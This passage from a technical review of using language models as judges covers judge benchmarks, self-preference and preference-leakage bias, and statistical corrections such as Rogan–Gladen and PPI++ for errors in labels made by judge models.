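| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |

Their scoring was probably more lenient than the original, given GPT-4o's result, but the improvement since GPT-4o is still very large. The improvement barely shows in MT-Bench results, where Llama agrees with people about as often as Gemini does, even though Llama picks the wrong answer on a third of the JudgeBench pairs.

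The best judges now score close to the maximum on JudgeBench. A model that can solve a problem can usually recognise the correct answer, so the scores are high mostly because current models can solve problems that were considered difficult in 2024. The benchmark's answer pairs have also been public since then, and some may be in the models' training data. The scores are therefore little evidence that judges are reliable on problems that current models can't solve.

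Newer tests still show differences between judges. *RankJudge* (2026) generates synthetic multi-turn conversations with known types of failure and rates 21 judges on an Elo scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959, followed by GPT-5.5 with 1867. Claude Opus 4.7 reached only 1510, below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper takes this as evidence that being good at answering does not make a model good at judging. Opus may also have scored lower because it wrote less, at 549 tokens per comparison to Gemini's 1,723. But output length can't be the main factor in general, because several judges that wrote 7,000 to 10,000 tokens ranked in the middle.

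Reference answers still help strong judges. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro agreed with human labels on 92.2% of 720 plans when it had a reference and on 80.8% when it didn't.

Sometimes a judge misses an error only because it was not shown the evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

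Kumar and colleagues compared three judges on a larger set of such cases, using balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source text and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but without the source text it did worse than any judge did with it.

A reference answer is not always a good substitute for the source. On news summaries, a judge given only a correct reference summary performed close to chance. Giving the judge both the reference and the original article removed 82% of the improvement in precision that the article alone had provided. The judge may have treated differences from the reference as mistakes, even though an article can have many acceptable summaries.

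Some judges lower their scores too little when the information they need is missing. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 judges that grade answers about images. One test replaced the image with a black one and deleted the question, leaving no basis for a good score. Gemini 3 Pro lowered its scores by 99% of the possible amount, but GPT-5.1 by only 20%. When only the question was deleted, even Gemini 3 Pro lowered its scores by just 28%.

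### Expert work

In professional fields, a model judge may give too much credit for work that looks competent. *FrontierFinance* (2026) compared a model judge with human experts on 25 long financial tasks. A detailed rubric raised the correlation between their scores from 0.20 to 0.62, but the judge still scored the models' work higher than the experts did. The paper also left Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of its comparison of token use and performance, because the judge paired with it appeared to favour its own work.

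The largest recent comparison is *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, August 2026), which recruited 47 business experts. They wrote 413 tasks based on cases they had worked on and spent more than 4,000 hours grading six models' answers. Two experts graded each answer, using a general rubric and a task-specific checklist. DeepSeek v4-Pro then graded the same answers in the same way.

The judge's rankings of the models agreed more with each expert's than the experts' rankings agreed with each other. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical orderings, was 0.47 to 0.51 between the judge and an expert, and 0.34 to 0.43 between two experts. Arnal and colleagues call this an artefact of the judge's more extreme scores. That explanation is doubtful, because τ depends only on the order of the answers, which stretching the scores does not change. More likely, the experts' individual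 rankings were noisy, as people's votes were on MT-Bench.

The scores themselves do support the researchers' concern. These are the averages for four of the models:

| Model | Rubric out of 5, experts | Rubric out of 5, judge | Checklist, experts | Checklist, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
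| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge ranked all six models in the same order as the experts on both the rubric and the checklist. On the rubric, it overrated the best models and underrated the worst, which made the gap between first and last about two thirds wider. On the checklist, it was stricter than the experts with every model. A company could safely have used this judge to choose between GPT-5.5 and Mistral Large, but would have been misled about whether GPT-5.5's work was good enough, because the judge scored it too high on the rubric and too low on the checklist. Only one judge was tested, so others may err differently.

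## Do model judges favour their own outputs and those of their students?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. Zheng and colleagues looked for it in 2023 but had too little data to reach a conclusion. It is hard to measure because a model may prefer its own answers when they are in fact better. Later experiments show that judges often rate their own answers more favourably than other judges rate them, but that authorship explains less of this difference than researchers first thought.

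### Recognition and preference

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model summarise 2,000 news articles. They then showed each model one of its own summaries next to one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

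The summaries had no human ratings, but the models' preferences conflicted. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged the same pairs by the same standard, the probabilities they gave to their own summaries being better would add up to 1. The total was above 1 for every pair of models, so the judges' standards differed in a way that favoured their own summaries.

To test whether recognition causes this preference, the researchers used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. Accuracy rose above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. This relationship was roughly linear and held even when the training and test articles came from different datasets.

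They also checked some other explanations:

- A model might recognise its summaries because they are better. But judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries to those of the retrained models, so the training had not improved the writing.
- The recognition training might have had some unrelated side effect. The researchers therefore trained other models on tasks such as comparing the summaries' length or vowel count, and these models fell on the same line.
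- If recognition matters, false labels should change the verdict. When the researchers swapped the labels showing who wrote each summary, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the one labelled as their own on one dataset. On the other dataset, and with Llama 2, the swap had no clear effect.

Panickssery and colleagues accept that a correlation doesn't prove a cause. Their training method suggests a simpler explanation. They trained a model to choose its own summary from a pair, then tested its preferences on the same kind of pair, so it may just have kept choosing as it had learned to. Two of the three judges were also very unreliable. Before the extra training, GPT-3.5 reversed 58% of its preferences when the summaries swapped places, and Llama 2 reversed 89%. Without human ratings, the experiment couldn't show how often a preference was deserved.

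### Deserved and undeserved preference

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check which answer was correct. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. For pairs with exactly one correct answer, the researchers calculated two figures:

- **Legitimate self-preference** is the share of a judge's choices of its own answer in which that answer was correct.
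- **Harmful self-preference** is how often the judge chose its own answer in the pairs where that answer was wrong and the other was right.

When the largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, judged answers to competition mathematics problems, its choice was legitimate about 97% of the times it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

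These figures are compatible because the model made few mistakes. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct in 90 of 100 pairs, and it chooses that answer in all 90 and in 9 of the 10 pairs where it is wrong. Then 91% of its choices of itself (90 of 99) are legitimate, but its harmful self-preference is 90% (9 of 10). A judge that always chose itself without reading the answers would get nearly the same result.

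Chen and colleagues also found that models that solved more problems were more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. This is weaker support for strong judges than it seems, because better problem solvers would be right more often even if every judge always chose its own answer. The harmful cases are more informative, and stronger models generally did worse in them. Writing out reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, and models trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning traces had the lowest rates.

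### Replacing the judge's mistake with another model's

A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control that they call the evaluator-quality baseline. They take a question on which the judge's answer lost to a better one, and replace the judge's answer with a losing answer from another model. The better answer stays the same. The effect of authorship is then the average of

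P(judge chooses its own losing answer) − P(judge chooses the other model's losing answer)

If a judge gives a wrong answer a 50% chance of being better when the judge wrote it and 45% when another model did, only the 5-point difference is self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to four earlier experiments, with 16 models and more than 37,000 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and 44% showed no self-preference or a preference for other models' answers.

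Their results on the multiple-choice test MMLU show how much the models differ:

| Judge | Average probability given to its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.8% | 7.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

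The excess grows with model size and is too large to ignore in the largest models. The average reduction of 89.6% obscures this, because a result that turns negative counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Among the findings that stayed significant, the control removed only about three quarters of the apparent bias. The two largest excesses, for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, are based on only 58 and 50 mistakes, because these models made so few.

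The original news summaries gave the opposite result. When GPT-5 decided which summary was better, GPT-4 scored its own losing summaries about 20 points lower than other models' losing summaries. This weakens the claim that GPT-4 favoured its own work because it recognised it. But GPT-5's judgements of quality may be wrong, and the test doesn't distinguish summaries that lose narrowly from those that lose badly.

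Another possible flaw is that the judge may reach the same wrong answer again while judging, whereas another model may have made a different mistake. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar but less precise results.

A judge's gaps in knowledge can inflate its own score even if it treats all authors alike. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly but fail on different ones, and one of them grades both. It accepts every correct answer, rejects every wrong answer to a question it can solve, and accepts half of the wrong answers to questions it can't. It will give itself 90 and the other model 80. The evaluator-quality baseline would correctly show no self-preference, but the judge would still unfairly rank itself above an equally accurate model.

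With the new control, reasoning before the verdict reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, especially for Qwen models, so it is an unreliable remedy for self-preference itself. It may still be worth using, because reducing wrong verdicts is useful whatever their cause.

### Style, labels and more recent judges

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 open-ended questions with no correct answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10, and answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 counted as equal in quality. Each model then judged its own answers against equal ones, with each pair shown in both orders.

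Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. Bias ranged from −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias is the difference between two rates: it chose its own answer in both orders in 74.1% of pairs, and it chose a designated answer in both orders in 43.4% of pairs that contained only other models' answers.

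Subtracting the baseline doesn't seem to remove a judge's general taste in style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. The baseline uses each pair of other models' answers both ways round, so it is about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style the judge likes. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. The results are useful for showing which judges like the kind of answer they write, but a judge can have that preference without recognising its own answers.

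They also had the biased judges choose the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), with the majority deciding the winner. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. They describe the ordinary method as scoring each answer separately, so some of the reduction may come from comparing the answers directly.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated their own and one another's selections. A simple program could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. But when the judges didn't know the source, self-preference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the quality of the selections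 and excluded two judges whose ratings mostly fell on two neighbouring scores.

The preference returned when the selections carried authorship labels. On a seven-point scale, judges gave selections labelled "your own selection" about 4.9 and those labelled as another language model's about 4.5, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges rated the selections labelled as their own higher. Together with the swapped labels on the news summaries, this is good evidence that a claim of authorship can affect a verdict. Leaving such labels out easily avoids the problem.

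However, hiding the source doesn't remove self-preference from ordinary text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model ranked all eight answers to each question with their sources hidden. The paper measures self-preference as the average rank the other seven models gave an answer, minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the difference is 2 places.

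| Judge | Places by which it ranked its own answers higher | Share of other models' answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The last column shows why a judge's win rate for itself is a poor measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 almost always put its own answer first, but the other judges mostly favoured it too. The Qwen model usually ranked its own answers near the bottom, but still higher than the other judges did.

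The average barely changed when Ansari and colleagues removed the grading criteria, and it fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, when they showed the judges each model's name. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the effect of labels in the story experiment, because a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" doesn't identify the answer as the judge's own, as "your own selection" does. Detailed criteria don't seem to help. Ansari and colleagues cite *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for the finding that the bias persists even with objective yes-or-no criteria.

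When judges score the same answers, differences in answer quality can't explain why their scores differ. But Roytburg and colleagues identified a problem that this comparison doesn't rule out: a model that has learned something false about a drug may repeat the error in its answer and then miss it as a judge, while other judges catch it. The comparison also doesn't show which judges are right, since doctors had not finished reviewing the answers.

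*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in judges of image captions. All 12 favoured their own captions, and some also favoured those of related models. The analysis puts every judge's scores on a common scale, so it shows which models a judge favours but not by how many points. Combining several judges reduced the bias.

### Preference leakage

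A judge may also favour a student that has learned to write like it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this *Preference Leakage*, and define it as score inflation caused by the judge being related to the model that generated the student's training data. The two can be the same model or belong to the same family, or one can be trained on the other's outputs or start from its parameters.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two pretrained models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They then compared these students in pairs, using the two models that had generated each pair's training answers as judges.

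For each student, let w be its win rate according to the judge that wrote its training data, and v its win rate according to the other judge. With m = (w + v)/2, the student's relative gain from its own teacher is

(w − m) / m

The preference leakage score is the average of this gain for the two students. Suppose that GPT-4o and Gemini each rank their own student first, picking it in 60% of comparisons and the other student in 40%. Then m = 50% for each student, and each gain is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%, so the leakage score is also 20%.

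The measured scores, averaged over two sets of test questions, were:

| Generators, also used as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

It isn't clear why the last pair shows almost no leakage. Li and colleagues had three people compare students' answers to 100 questions, and found that Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least. They suggest that a generator with a distinctive style gives its students more to copy. This can't be the whole explanation, because if GPT-4o favoured its own student and Llama were neutral, the two judges would still give different win rates and the score would be positive. A score near zero means that the judges largely agreed, perhaps because they favour similar answers.

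The score also can't show which judge is wrong, only that the judges' disagreement follows the training data. Other evidence suggests that GPT-4, at least, makes mistakes in its students' favour. The researchers collected comparisons with human verdicts in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4 or a related model. GPT-4 wrongly chose the student 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly chose the other model. Telling it to be impartial didn't help. Adjusting its verdicts using similar examples with human labels reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

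Leakage depended on how closely the judge and generator were related. These scores are for Mistral students, comparing the GPT and Gemini families:

| Relationship of judge to generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo judging a student of GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo judging a student of GPT-4o | 2.8% |

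The second row matters in practice because the judge's influence weakened little over two rounds of training. The last row may partly reflect the older judges' inconsistency, since random verdicts would also bring the score closer to zero.

Mixing the generated answers with human-written ones, or with answers from several other models, reduced leakage. Leakage rose with the share of data that came from the judge, and Li and colleagues found no safe threshold between 10% and 70%. The type of training mattered more. Leakage averaged 5.2% when the student wrote pairs of answers and trained on the generators' choices between them. Showing a model a few of the generator's examples in its prompt produced no leakage.

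The judges don't appear to recognise their students. When asked which answers came from a model trained on their data, they did about as well as guessing. The answers did differ recognisably, since a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, and removing the formatting had almost as large an effect. This suggests that the judges' preference comes more from the students' learned habits of style than from recognition. These habits are visible in the text, unlike the hidden preferences that students can pick up from lists of numbers.

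Leakage may have affected some earlier comparisons. In one, GPT-4 gave Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, a higher win rate than Humpback, which was trained largely on web text. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 than on one based on human votes. That difference is small and comes from only three models, so it is weak evidence about leaderboards in general.

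A similar problem can affect tests of judges. GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations in the published version of *RankJudge*, where it ranked second as a judge and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. When Opus wrote the conversations instead, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh, so Opus's poor result on the published test was at least partly due to which model wrote it. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote neither version and ranked first on both, which makes its lead more convincing.

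### Choosing a judge

The best judge is a capable model that comes from a different developer than the models it compares and did not write their training data. It must be capable because a judge that can't solve the problems will accept wrong answers from any model. But a capable judge shouldn't grade its own outputs, since the strongest models had the largest remaining self-preference in Roytburg and colleagues' tests.

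Researchers can't always tell whether two models are related, because developers rarely disclose all their training data and some models have trained on a competitor's outputs. Judges also don't always favour models from their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured smaller models from their own families, by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family.

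A panel from several developers is therefore safer than a single judge assumed to be neutral. *CoEval* (2026) also drops any judge that shares a developer with the model being graded. Dropping these judges left every ranking unchanged and moved scores by at most 0.016, so the rule may add little if the panel is already varied. It also means that different models are graded by different panels, and one panel may be stricter. Comparing ranks or adjusting for each judge's strictness would reduce this problem.

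If a panel is too expensive, a second judge on a sample of the answers can at least reveal a problem. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), GPT-5 gave its own lessons 81.8%, about 20 points more than Gemini 3 Pro gave them. Gemini gave its own lessons 88.8%, about 9 points more than GPT-5 did. A developer who needs to know which scores are right needs human labels. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) points out that overall agreement with people can hide a particular judge's biases. The human-labelled sample should therefore include answers from the judge itself and from its students, so that the developer can check directly for favouritism.

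Developers who use a judge during training should use a different one for the final test. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) chooses all its training settings with one judge and never uses the test judge's scores for them. The two judges should also be unrelated, because leakage occurs between models in the same family.

There is strong evidence that related judges give more favourable verdicts, but weaker evidence that those verdicts are wrong, especially for open-ended work. This preference matters more when the models being compared are close. In the medical study, the average ranks of five of the eight models fell within 1.25 places, about the same as the average self-preference of 1.22 places. A single related judge could easily have reordered those five, but it would probably still have put Claude Opus 5 near the top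 and the two Qwen models near the bottom.

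## Can errors in model-made labels be corrected statistically?

If a judge's error rates are known, simple algebra can convert the score it gives into an estimate of the true score. Measuring the error rates requires human labels, which limits how much work a judge can save. The correction applies only to averages, such as a model's accuracy or win rate, and doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong.

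### From the judged score to the true one

Suppose a judge marks each of a model's answers as correct or incorrect. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of truly correct answers that it accepts. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of truly incorrect answers that it rejects, so it wrongly accepts a share 1 − q₀ of them. If the model's true accuracy is θ, the judged pass rate is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

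Take a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, and a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. The judge accepts 54 of the 60 correct answers and 12 of the 40 incorrect ones, for a score of 66%. The size and direction of the error depend on how good the model is:

| True accuracy | Judged pass rate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 51% | +16 |
| 60% | 66% | +6 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |

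This judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones, so differences between models look smaller than they are. The 25-point gap between the models at 35% and 60% shrinks to 15 points in their scores. The judge's errors multiply every gap by the same factor, q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.6 here.

Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For a judged pass rate of 66%, the corrected rate is 0.36/0.6, or 60%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026). They estimated the win rates of six models in Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and human votes on 10% of the comparisons to measure its error rates. The correction brought the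 average error close to zero for all six models, but the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

### The cost of estimating the error rates

The intervals are wide because the error rates are themselves estimates. If the judge grades n outputs, and people have labelled m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect outputs to measure its errors, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

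[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Suppose the example has 200 human labels, half on correct outputs and half on incorrect ones. With 1,000 judged outputs, the standard error is 0.050, so a 95% interval extends about 10 points on either side of the estimate. With unlimited judged outputs, the first term disappears, but the standard error falls only to 0.043.

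A developer could instead ignore the judge and have people label 200 random outputs, which would give a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or 0.035. Using the judge makes the estimate less precise, even with unlimited verdicts. Dividing by 0.6 restores the true gaps between models but magnifies every error in the estimated rates.

The comparison slightly favors the judge, because when 60% of outputs are correct, people have to label about 250 random ones to find 100 that are incorrect. Lee and colleagues reduce the uncertainty by using a small pilot sample to decide whether to collect more labels on correct or incorrect outputs, but in this example an even split is already close to ideal.

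They also work out when the corrected score beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited judged outputs. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%. If both are 90%, the judge helps when the true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 everyday instructions, where the comparisons were easier.

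### Using the human labels twice

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses human labels only to measure the judge. But if people label a random sample of outputs, the share they mark correct is already an estimate of the model's accuracy. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts from this estimate and uses the judge to adjust it:

estimate = Ȳ + λ(p − p_cal)

Ȳ is the share of the human-labelled sample that people marked correct. The judge's pass rate is p_cal on that sample and p on the much larger set of outputs without human labels. If p_cal is higher than p, the sample probably contains unusually good answers, so the estimate should be lower than Ȳ, by an amount that depends on the weight λ.

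Suppose people mark 63% of the sample as correct, and the judge passes 69% of the sample but 66% of the larger set. With λ = 0.64, the estimate is 0.63 + 0.64 × (0.66 − 0.69), or about 61%. The judge's tendency to pass too many answers cancels out because it raises both pass rates equally.

The original version of PPI sets λ to 1, which can do worse than ignoring a poor judge. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) instead chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. With unlimited judged outputs, the best λ is the covariance between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, divided by the variance of the verdicts. In the example, this is 0.144/0.224, or 0.64. The methods compare as follows with 200 random human labels and unlimited judged outputs:

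| Method | λ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 0.035 |
| PPI++ | 0.64 | 0.027 |
| Original PPI | 1 | 0.030 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 0.044 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimator can be included in this table because it gives the same result as the PPI formula with λ = 1/(q₀ + q₁ − 1) if its error rates come from the same random sample. The standard error is 0.044 instead of 0.043 because a random sample would contain about 120 correct and 80 incorrect outputs. A weight of 1.67 is far too large here because it moves the estimate by 1.67 points for every point of difference between the judge's two pass rates, and much of that difference is noise.

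In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that the original PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance possible for any standard estimator without further assumptions.

One test of the methods used human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Only 10% of the votes, 41 to 49 for each pair of models, served as human labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. The uncorrected win rates had narrow intervals but were much less accurate than those intervals suggested. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the uncorrected interval never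 contained the true value in 1,000 random splits.

PPI++ was clearly the better correction, but these judges seem to have added almost nothing to the human votes. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges' sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is no better than chance, so their labels held little useful information for any method to extract.

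### The "twice the data" limit

How much a judge helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the true labels. With unlimited judged outputs, PPI++ is as precise as using human labels alone with 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many of them. In the example, ρ² is 0.385, so PPI++ with 200 human labels is as precise as about 325 human labels alone.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this factor is at most 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. The proof has several conditions:

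- The true labels and the judge's verdicts are both yes-or-no.
- People label a random sample of the outputs.
- The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average.
- The judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers.

No clever choice of formula can get around the limit under these conditions, and neither can more judged outputs.

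The last condition matters because a judge can easily agree with the true labels when most answers are correct. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a judge accepts 95% of its answers at random. The judge's verdicts are correct 90.5% of the time, and its acceptance rate matches the model's accuracy, but the verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong. A useful judge has to find the few wrong answers, and a judge less accurate than the model makes more mistakes than the model does.

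The limit rises when the judge is better than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the limit is 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many could in principle make each human label as useful as four labels without the judge. The actual gain can be much smaller. In the example, the judge is wrong on 18% of outputs and the model on 40%, so the limit is 4.4, but each human label is only as useful as 1.6 labels without the judge.

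In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with yes-or-no verdicts, the factor stayed below 2 on MT-Bench. On MMLU, it exceeded 2 only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probability for an answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict consistently raised the factor. With this change, the factor rose slightly above 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B.

Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A developer can also use a method that allows some bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a plausible range calculated from the human labels. This prevents extreme estimates when labels are scarce, but introduces some bias if the true rates fall outside the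 range. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. A version with separate error rates for outputs on which the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%. These reductions are useful, but developers would still need a similar number of human labels.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests using a judge if ρ² is at least 0.4 and rejecting it if ρ² is below 0.2. By the formula above, each label is worth 1.67 labels when ρ² is 0.4 and 1.25 when it is 0.2. The judge in the example falls just short of 0.4, even though 82% of its verdicts are right.

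Arawjo also warns against running significance tests on raw judge scores, even after checking that the judge agrees well with people. In simulations with numeric scores, false positives were most likely when agreement was "almost perfect" by common measures. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small systematic bias appears statistically significant.

### When error rates differ between models

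A practical disadvantage of PPI++ is that it needs new human labels for every model. Suppose a developer reuses the labels from the model with 60% accuracy to evaluate a new model whose true accuracy is 40%. The judge passes 54% of the new model's answers, so PPI++ with λ = 0.64 gives 0.60 + 0.64 × (0.54 − 0.66), or about 52%. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.54 − 0.3)/0.6, which is exactly 40%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, despite its higher variance.

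But this only works if the judge has the same error rates for both models. Self-preference and preference leakage give good reason to doubt this, since a judge that favours its own student models will accept more of their mistakes. Suppose two models both have a true accuracy of 60%, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.7 for one and 0.6 for the other. Their judged scores are 66% and 70%. Correcting both with the first model's error rates widens this false gap from 4 points to almost 7.

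Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines this problem using Youden's J:

J = q₀ + q₁ − 1

A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often has a J of 0. Rogan–Gladen divides by J, so a low J magnifies both random noise and any mismatch in error rates. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends J for choosing between judges because, unlike plain agreement, it doesn't depend on how many of the answers are correct. Fiedler uses J to decide whether to trust a corrected score, and compares it between models to check whether they can share one set of error rates.

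The most striking example comes from the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, Fiedler obtained these estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
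| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and correcting both models with the same error rates more than doubled the error. The judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing the raw gap of −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33, so the shared error rates apparently came from Qwen's answers. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated its lead, and its interval also excluded the true value.

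Comparing J between the two models would have revealed the problem in biology, but this check doesn't always work. On mathematics questions, Gemma was only 0.3 points more accurate than the other model. Their J values were not clearly different, yet the shared correction with the same judge put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. When two models are this close, small differences in the judge's error rates can change which one appears more accurate.

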